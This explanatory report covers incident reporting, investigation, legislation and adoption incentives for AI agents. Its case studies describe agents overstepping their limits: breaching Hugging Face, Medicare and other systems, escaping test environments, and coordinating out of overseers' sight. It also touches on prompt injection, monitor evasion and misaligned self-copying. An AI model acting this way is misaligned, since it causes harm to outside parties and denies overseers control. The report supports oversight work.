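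Liability would give certifiers a financial reason to be careful. For example, a certifier that approved the purchasing agent's spending limit without testing it might have to compensate a firm that relied on the certificate and lost its $8,000 deposit. Certifiers might respond by charging more or certifying only trivial facts. Liability rules would have to distinguish a certifier that skipped the tests from one that tested carefully and missed an unusual fault.

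## Who learns that an agent has caused harm, and what do they do?

A certifier can revoke a certificate only after learning that the agent has broken a certified limit, and someone else often sees the evidence first. When the purchasing agent orders 400 monitors, a salesperson at the supplier may be the first to suspect a mistake. The agent's vendor could check whether the same fault affects its other customers, but it may not hear about the order unless the firm or the supplier reports it.

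*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an *incident* as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formally notifying an authority, from incident response, which is containing and repairing the harm. The slides warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. An authority that receives a report about the purchasing agent may have no way to stop it.

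### What a reporting channel needs

A reporting channel needs a place to send reports, a filter for false ones, and someone with a duty to act on the rest.

The place to report harm has to be easy to find for a victim who has never dealt with the operator. Many websites already publish a security.txt file with an address for reporting security flaws. An operator that signs its agents' web requests could publish a similar contact next to its public keys. The supplier could then use the signature on the order to find the vendor's incident team. A victim who can't identify the operator needs a public body or a shared service that can pass the report on.

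Agents could also file reports. If another agent sent the purchasing agent a prompt injection, for example, the purchasing agent's software could forward the message, the time and the sender's agent ID within seconds, while a person might forget to save these details. But agents can send false reports, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, faster than people can read them.

Suppose a reporting channel receives 2 genuine reports and 200 false ones a day, and its filter lets through 95% of the genuine reports and 2% of the false ones. Staff then see about six reports a day, two of them genuine. If agents raise the number of false reports to 20,000 a day, the same filter lets through about 400 of them, and staff could easily miss the two genuine ones. A stricter filter would discard more genuine reports. Staff could instead start with reports that carry a valid signature or a log extract,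 and read a random sample of the rejected reports to find the filter's mistakes.

In July 2026 an agent accidentally tested a filter of this kind. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Officials didn't explain why, so it is hard to judge whether the filter would catch another false tip.

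The person who receives a report also needs a deadline and the authority to act on it. For the monitor order, the vendor might give its incident team an hour to pause the agent and a day to search other customers' recent orders for the same error. A public body might need the power to demand records from an operator that doesn't reply.

### What an investigator has to find out

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single fault. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

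- *System factors* are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions or an error in the software around the model.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page that contains a prompt injection.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind.

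An incident often has more than one kind of cause, and each may need a different fix. For example, if a prompt injection leads an agent to send out private data, the operator could filter the agent's inputs better or block the website that carried the injection.

For the monitor order, an investigator could start with these hypotheses:

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
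| The vendor's latest update adds a zero when it fills in forms | System | The vendor's change log and the software's inputs and outputs |
| The supplier sells monitors in packs of ten, and the form asks for packs | Contextual | A copy of the page as it was that day |
| A web page instructed the agent to order more | Contextual | Everything the agent read before the order |
| The agent confused the quantity with another number on the page | Cognitive | The agent's reasoning trace and final command |

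A *reasoning trace* is the text that many models write while working towards an answer. It may contain the mistake in plain words, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

They want investigators to have the activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools needed to tell such causes apart. A report should include the exact versions of the model and the agent, the tools the agent used, and any log entries that don't expose private data. The developer and the operator should keep the more sensitive material and provide it on request. This includes complete logs, records of recent changes, and the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

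An investigator may also need to rerun the agent to see whether it repeats the mistake. This requires the same model version, settings and inputs. Even then the result may differ, as participants pointed out at a NIST workshop described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Investigating harm caused by an agent depends on how long companies keep their records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt for no storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or does other risky work, even if nobody has reported a problem. Otherwise, the vendor may have deleted the evidence by the time someone doing a quarterly review traces an unexplained $8,000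 deposit.

### Why public reports rarely explain the cause

The best-known public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on news articles. Ezell and colleagues found that these collections contain no activity logs, system details or information about tools. Investigators can use them to count how often something happens in an industry, but usually not to establish why it happens.

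Two self-driving cars of the same model might each injure someone, one because it misjudged another car's braking and the other because it misread a stop sign. A database could record both as the same kind of collision, although the manufacturer would have to fix a different fault in each case.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, let attackers obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices described what could happen, but not what the assistant's filters had checked or how the model had treated the hidden instructions, so outsiders couldn't judge how complete the repair was.

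Developers have much of the missing detail about their own systems, but they rarely share it, and no developer sees incidents across the whole industry. A regulator could demand this detail from all of them and compare the cases. It would need staff who can interpret the records, though, and Ezell and colleagues expect that expertise to be scarce.

Even a carefully built public collection of incidents can mislead readers about how often agents cause harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and a second person checked every record. In 336 of these events, an agent built on generative AI had taken some action, and 81 of those 336 (24%) had led to actual harm. That percentage is not the share of all agent failures that cause harm, because many records describe researchers demonstrating a weakness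 and other failures never become public. Nobody knows how many agents worked without incident, either.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, because someone has to analyse them and make changes. One method it mentions is fault-tree analysis, which starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could have caused it. In 2024 the researcher Mylius used language models to suggest such causes from incident reports, but the suggestions remain guesses if a report omits the logs.

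### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detailed logs but still couldn't tell whose agents were responsible.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous agent whose operator it does not know |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried out the attack |
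| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack |

OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the attack and of the company's finding. By the time Hugging Face made the intrusion public, it had also reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

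Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 logged events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company used an AI model to assemble the timeline, but had trouble finding one that would help, because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models. Other companies would benefit from arranging such access before they need it.

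The timeline helped Hugging Face decide what to repair. The company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

OpenAI's records contained much more information about how the agents had worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs.

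Attribution took at least a week from the attack, and it depended on OpenAI finding the activity and admitting to it. A careless or dishonest operator might never have looked, or could have kept quiet about what it found. The case shows that good logs on both sides make it possible to reconstruct what happened, but it is weak evidence that a victim could identify an uncooperative operator.

Earlier reporting inside OpenAI might have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-misses because they can expose weaknesses that will do harm later. Such reports help only if someone has the job of following them up.

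### An email to Services Australia

The Medicare case went worse, although OpenAI knew whose agent was responsible and whom it had affected. On June 18, 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicine got past restrictions on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

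OpenAI discovered the access on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next:

- At 2.42 am on September 10, OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed it that day.
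- At 2.12 pm on September 11, almost 36 hours later, the agency's cybersecurity team found it in a daily check.
- On September 14, after a weekend, the team began to verify that the reported weakness was real.

Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate on September 15. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. The agency first asked OpenAI for further details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

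The inbox received hoaxes, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, admitted that the agency could have managed it better. A filter that prioritised messages from verified senders might have helped. But OpenAI could have telephoned, or contacted the Australian Signals Directorate directly. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox.

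OpenAI said it had wanted to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It would be sensible for an operator to send a short notice as soon as it has good reason to think its agent was involved. The notice would give the time, the affected system and a person to call, and details could follow later. Services Australia could have used such a notice in August to save its logs and check its server for changes.

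OpenAI had no established rule to follow. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that around that time the company complained that the industry lacked standards for when and how to report such incidents. On September 16 it published its own framework, along with six reports that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying a public report can be reasonable, because attackers might use the same weakness before the victim repairs it. That risk doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who can't repair the weakness without knowing about it.

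### How long victims waited

As in the Medicare case, notification came late in Philadelphia, where police learned about the false murder tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and notified them on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| Incident | When it happened | Time until the operator discovered it | Further time until the victim heard from the operator | Total |
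|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | 7 to 9 days | 1 day, counting to the public announcement | 8 to 10 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | 54 days | 30 days | 84 days |

The Hugging Face case differs from the other two because the victim had found the attack on its own and was waiting only to learn who was behind it. In the other two cases, most of the delay came before the operator discovered the incident (64% for Medicare and 89% for Philadelphia). Even immediate notice after discovery would have left the police uninformed for 72 days, so better monitoring would have saved more time than faster notification.

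Other incidents have less precise dates. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The tests went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest breach may have gone undisclosed for more than three months. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar commentary by a security company executive, says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. It also lists Meta among the companies that disclosed incidents, but gives no dates for Meta's.

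Victims can lose evidence when they learn of the harm late, because audit logs expire. The commentary describes 90 days as a typical retention period. If Services Australia had kept its logs for that long, its entries for June 18 would have expired on September 16, six days after OpenAI's email and six days before the agency first asked OpenAI for more information. An organisation that receives such a notice should therefore save its logs before it verifies anything.

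### The practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review summarises them in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Some of the recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Prepare staff and procedures | Limit network access to an approved list, hold drills, and set up a channel for reports from outside |
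| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Monitor the model, its software, the machine and the network, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence<br>6. Stop the activity | Save the model and its logs, pause similar agents, and revoke credentials that the agent reached |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
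| Report | 8. Notify affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Inform the public | Send timelines and transcripts to the victim's own incident team |

Some of the steps go beyond ordinary computer security. The agencies advise operators to save the tool calls that their software rejected, because a blocked attempt may reveal more about what an agent was doing than its successful actions. They also recommend having people verify the key facts and checking findings with models from a different family, because a related model might share the original agent's errors.

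"Training-safe recovery" is the recommended practice of designing a recovery that neither reinforces the agent's harmful behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. After an incident, a developer may want to train the model to avoid the behaviour. But if the training penalises only what a monitor detected, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties on a model's reasoning trace had this effect.

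The document's central term is *SI control incident* (SI is the US government's term for AI). In such an incident, one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment can qualify even if it doesn't break into any system. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

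An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by a prompt injection or by a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger built into a model. The purchasing agent's order might be a control incident if the agent ignored the limit of 40 monitors because it misread a page, but not if the page contained an instruction to order 400.

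The distinction makes sense for research. A company measuring how often its agents depart from their instructions shouldn't mix those cases with attacks by outsiders, which existing cybersecurity procedures cover. The distinction is much less useful when a report first arrives, because the cause is often unknown. On July 16, Hugging Face couldn't tell who had instructed the agents that attacked it, or whether anyone had. A reporting channel should therefore accept both kinds of incident and let the investigator classify them.

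The voluntary incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are aimed mainly at developers that test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as emphasising systems that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. Under the practices, companies should first meet any legal reporting duties and can then choose to share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. If courts accept that benchmark, the practices could gain some legal force even though they are voluntary.

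### Are the victims left out?

In the TechRadar commentary, the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, argues that the agencies wrote for the wrong audience. He has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims to improve their defences. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and believes the true number is above 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

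He objects that the practices offer such victims little help. The recommended monitoring covers the developer's model, software, machines and network, but not the logins and access tokens through which an agent acts on somebody else's systems. A developer should revoke the credentials it controls, but the victim has to find and cancel its own. He also criticises the exclusion of prompt injections, because a company suffers the same damage whatever caused the agent's action.

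The criticism is partly unfair. Under Practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Services Australia would have benefited from this. But the document contains no procedure for the recipient to handle the notice, and in the Medicare case the recipient lost time as well.

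NIST's other plans partly answer the objection. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update its main incident-response guide, which organisations of all kinds use. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST also plans guidance on autonomous agents.

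In the meantime, the commentary's advice to potential victims is mostly sensible. It recommends publishing a contact that AI developers can find, keeping logs for longer than 90 days, and verifying an agent's account of its actions. It also advises companies to share their own near-misses, because a developer can see what its agent requested but not always what the request did to someone else's system.

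### Legal duties to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes two such duties, one for the most capable general-purpose models and one for systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
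| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, defined the same way | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
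| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined in similar terms | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

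A voluntary EU code of practice defines "without undue delay" more precisely. Companies that sign it promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The second EU duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so the postponement of the high-risk rules probably delays that duty in practice.

None of these provisions requires the company to tell the victim. Data breach laws sometimes do, but they mostly bind the organisation that held the data. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, that organisation must inform the people affected if a breach puts them at high risk. In a case like Medicare, this duty would fall on the agency whose system the agent had entered, and the agency could warn people only if it knew about the breach.

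The triggers also exclude many of the incidents described above. California's law covers catastrophic harm, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare access would probably not have qualified, and the false police tip almost certainly would not. The Hugging Face attack is more debatable, especially under the EU code, which mentions cyberattacks. It is less clear how the EU's duty applies to an unreleased model.

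Shorter deadlines would help less than they appear to, because they generally run from when the company learns of the incident. Even if a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare access and the police tip, and the companies had told the victims when they told the authorities, the victims would still have waited 57 and 75 days respectively.

California gives victims a way to start the process themselves. Its law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. A victim could file a report without knowing which company's agent was responsible, but only if the harm was serious enough to meet the law's definition of such an incident.

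No law in the table would require anyone to report the order for 400 monitors, because the loss is too small and the purchasing vendor hasn't trained an advanced model. The firm can fill this gap in its contract with the vendor, for example by requiring the vendor to notify it within 24 hours of any order that exceeds the firm's instructions. Participants in the NIST workshop recommended such contract terms. These terms don't protect the supplier, which has no contract with the vendor. If enough operators are willing to promise to report errors to everyone affected, the supplier could accept large orders only from those operators' agents.

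## Who has reason to adopt these features, and how wide must adoption be?

Suppose a supplier accepts large orders from agents only if their operators promise to report errors. It would lose most of those orders if one operator in 20 made the promise, but very few if 19 in 20 did. Agent IDs and certificates also depend on wide adoption, while some other features help a firm that adopts them alone.

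### What one firm can do alone

Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks help with a malfunctioning agent even if hardly anyone else uses them. They suggest that organisations with few resources could start with these two features. The firm that wanted 40 monitors, for example, can back up its stock database and have its bank hold large payments for approval, whatever its suppliers do.

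IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports similar advice from security specialists. One of them, Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway that looks for spikes in activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials.

| Feature | Who has to take part | Value to a single adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight layer | The operator | High |
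| Rollback | The operator for its own systems, and counterparties for orders and payments | High for its own systems, limited elsewhere |
| Revocable credentials | The issuer and every service that accepts them | High inside one company |
| Escrow | A buyer, a seller and a third party | None alone, but three parties are enough |
| Agent channel | A service and the agents that visit it | Depends on whether agents use it |
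| Incident reporting | Operators, victims and whoever receives the reports | Some, and more as others join |
| Agent IDs and certificates | Issuers, operators and counterparties | Low |

### Network effects and rival standards

Agent IDs have a *network effect*, which means each participant gains more from them as others join. Suppose agents visit services at random. If 10% of agents carry IDs and 10% of services check them, an ID is useful in 1% of all visits (10% × 10%). If both shares rise to 50%, it is useful in 25%.

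Early on, neither vendors nor suppliers have much reason to adopt agent IDs first. A vendor that issues IDs pays for something most suppliers ignore, and a supplier that requires them loses orders. A large participant can change this. If a marketplace that handled a third of agents' purchases required IDs, most vendors would probably issue them to keep their access, and smaller suppliers could then check the same IDs at little cost.

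Incompatible ID formats reduce the benefit of adoption. If each operator and each service chooses one format, and format *i* has a share *p*ᵢ on both sides, services can read an agent's ID in Σ*p*ᵢ² of visits. That is 33% for three equally popular formats, and 66% if one has 80% and the others have 10% each. A service can support all three, but it must then maintain and secure three systems.

Some companies may prefer incompatible systems because customers are less likely to leave them. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, compares this to a business that can't transfer its Google Maps profile to Yelp. A vendor whose agents had built up a good record on one marketplace would have to start again elsewhere. Chan looks to two standards bodies, the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, to agree on common protocols. Many of these could extend existing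 protocols.

### Agent channels

An *agent channel* is an entry point that separates agents' traffic to a service from all other traffic. The supplier could keep its ordinary website for people and offer agents an API. It could then limit each agent to 60 requests a minute and hold any order above 100 units for confirmation. If a prompt injection began to spread among visiting agents, the supplier could suspend the whole channel while human customers kept shopping.

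Agents would use the channel mainly because it is easier to use than a website. An API returns prices and stock in a fixed format, whereas on a website an agent has to navigate menus and pop-ups. This advantage shrinks as agents get better at using pages designed for people.

Suppose an order through the website costs the vendor $0.40 in computing and fails 10% of the time, and each failure costs $2 of someone's time. The average cost is $0.60 per order. An order through the channel costs $0.05 in computing and fails 1% of the time, for an average of $0.07. If the channel's limits and delays cost the vendor another $0.20 per order, the total is $0.27, and the channel is still cheaper. But if a better agent can use the website for $0.10 in computing and fails only 1% of the time, the average cost through the website falls to $0.12, and the website becomes cheaper than the channel.

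The supplier could respond by offering discounts or faster delivery through the channel, or by making the website harder for agents to use. Chan describes defences that feed agents irrelevant content or alter a page in ways people can't see. He doubts these defences will work indefinitely, because developers are trying to make agents harder to mislead.

### What agent products disclose

The AI Agent Index records what companies publish about their agents. For the 2025 edition, released in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues selected 30 prominent products, including chat assistants, browser agents and workplace platforms, from 95 candidates. They filled in 45 fields for each product from public information and invited the developers to correct the entries.

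| Feature | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A way to stop the agent | Four products that run autonomously, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, documented none |
| Identification to websites | Seven products published a stable user-agent header and IP addresses, while at least six imitated ordinary browsers |
| Usable records | Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reached a limit |
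| Safety tests | Five published internal results, and seven had information about outside tests |

A company may have a feature that it doesn't document, and some of these products have changed since the researchers collected their data at the end of 2025. Still, the results suggest that companies are more likely to offer a feature when it benefits their own customers. Customers want to be able to stop their agents, and all but a few products documented a way to do so. Identification mostly benefits the websites that agents visit, and far fewer products offered it.

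### Who gains and who pays?

Operators pay for most of these features, which require engineering time and extra computing for monitoring. In return, they may attract customers who would otherwise consider an agent too risky. Users gain control over their agents but face higher prices and lose some privacy. Platforms pay to build channels and check IDs, and get less spam and fewer disputed orders.

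The people harmed by an agent's mistakes often have the most to gain from these features, but they have the least influence over adoption because they aren't the vendor's customers. Suppose that each year a check on large orders costs the vendor $50,000 and prevents 20 mistakes, each of which would cost a customer $1,000 and a supplier $4,000. The check prevents $100,000 of harm, but customers save only $20,000, so they wouldn't pay enough to cover its cost. If the vendor had to compensate suppliers for their losses, it would have good reason to install the check, because doing so would save it $80,000 a year.

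Insurers could create a similar incentive for operators. An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has to pay for them, so it can charge more to insure an agent that has no oversight layer, or refuse to insure it. The insurer needs records of past losses to set the price, but operators seldom share them. It also has no reason to count harm that its policy doesn't cover.

### Private companies, governments and gatekeepers

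Chan expects private companies to supply most agent infrastructure. Developers will build spending limits, previews and undo functions because people prefer agents they can control, and platforms will build ways to admit useful agents and block malicious ones. But a company might still set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo function, so some regulation may be necessary, just as regulation was needed to make fraudulent credit card charges easier to dispute.

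The incentives are weakest for risks that spread across many companies. If several businesses use the same agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack all of them with one prompt injection on a supplier's website. No single customer would choose an agent because it reduced this risk. Possible remedies include pooling anonymised records from different companies to detect signs of widespread failure, and *circuit breakers*, which temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. In finance, regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash, and the US government created a council to monitor such risks only after the 2008 crisis.

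Chan thinks only one gap clearly requires government action now. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID, the government has to provide a way to verify that ID, such as a public key. For other gaps, he recommends monitoring first, for example by having consumer protection agencies test new agents. If problems emerge, governments could convene companies, regulate them or build the infrastructure themselves.

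The main worry about this approach is that large platforms could use their control over which agents enter their marketplaces to favour their own. Chan acknowledges that platforms could give preferred agents higher request limits or secretly exempt them from anti-bot defences, but considers it unclear whether this will happen.

It can be hard to tell whether a store restricts outside agents to protect its customers or to favour its own business. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Amazon argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision about whether to admit them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's access, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business. Accurate agent IDs would help Amazon protect its customers,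 but because Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, they would also make it easier for Amazon to exclude a competitor.

Chan's case for delaying government intervention is that governments may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure, users may fear surveillance or censorship, and lobbying may distort the result. But network effects make waiting risky too. Once most suppliers rely on one company's list of approved agents, a new vendor has to get onto that list, even if its rules are unfair. Before then, governments could take the fairly modest precaution of requiring large platforms to publish their admission rules and hear appeals.

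### Laws on stopping agents

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on July 23, would require some companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off one account or all users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. These include interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

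The bill would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop the system cost more than $100 million. It could also cover a company that builds its product on someone else's model. The purchasing vendor would presumably earn too little to qualify, though the supplier of its model might qualify. The department would update these definitions every year.

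Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses whether the bill would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes events during structured testing, and that attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model. One could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped their test environment. Even then, the bill might not apply because OpenAI was not yet offering that model to others.

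A shutdown order could also harm businesses that depend on the model, so the bill asks the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping one model would not necessarily stop an agent, which could switch to another company's model, possibly one from abroad. A stop that acts only on models would therefore need very wide adoption.

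On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch. Lieu will be in the House Democratic leadership in the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

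Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked the request, objecting that such an open-ended requirement might affect search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The House bill's thresholds partly address that objection. The Senate could still consider Kennedy's bill in the ordinary way.

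Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Two representatives announced it in September but had not introduced it by the middle of that month, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Common guidelines could reduce the problem of rival standards if operators and services chose to follow them.

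Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The rule has no revenue threshold, so it covers small companies. It will apply from December 2027 to uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buying monitors is not a high-risk use, so the purchasing agent would not need a stop button under this rule.

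Governments can also encourage adoption through their purchasing. On September 23, 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered the state to develop safeguards for the AI it buys, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems, MeriTalk reports. A vendor that built a kill switch to win Oregon's business could offer it to other customers at little extra cost.

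## Which features would hold against a more capable agent?

Wide adoption of these features won't help much if a more capable agent can get round them. A kill switch that reliably stops today's purchasing agent might fail against a successor that can run somewhere else. There is little direct evidence on this, so many of the answers are inferred from how each feature works.

### Errors, misuse and misalignment

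An agent can cause harm because it makes a mistake, because someone misuses it, or because it is *misaligned*, which here means it pursues aims its operator rejects. A safeguard that works against one of these threats may fail against another.

| Threat | Example | Who tries to get round the safeguards? | Likely effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent orders 400 monitors instead of 40 | Nobody | Fewer mistakes, but costlier ones if people give the agent more authority |
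| Misuse | A thief takes over the firm's account and has the agent send monitors to another address | The thief, with the agent's help | More skilful fraud for less effort |
| Misalignment | The agent spends the firm's money on computing for copies of itself | The agent | More ways round each safeguard |

An agent that orders 400 monitors by mistake has no reason to forge its ID or tamper with a log, so even a weak safeguard may catch the error. A misaligned agent may look for gaps in the safeguards, but its operator wants them to work and usually controls the machines. Misuse is hardest to deal with when the operator is responsible for it, because a scammer who runs a model on their own hardware can remove the oversight layer. That leaves only the defences of the people and services the agent contacts.

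Chan and colleagues consider oversight layers and rollbacks most useful against misuse and misalignment. They think identity binding and agent IDs can both address harm and help agents cooperate. But the scammer's case suggests that an oversight layer prevents misuse only if someone other than the culprit runs it.

### Five questions for each feature

Five questions help to predict how a feature would cope with a more capable agent:

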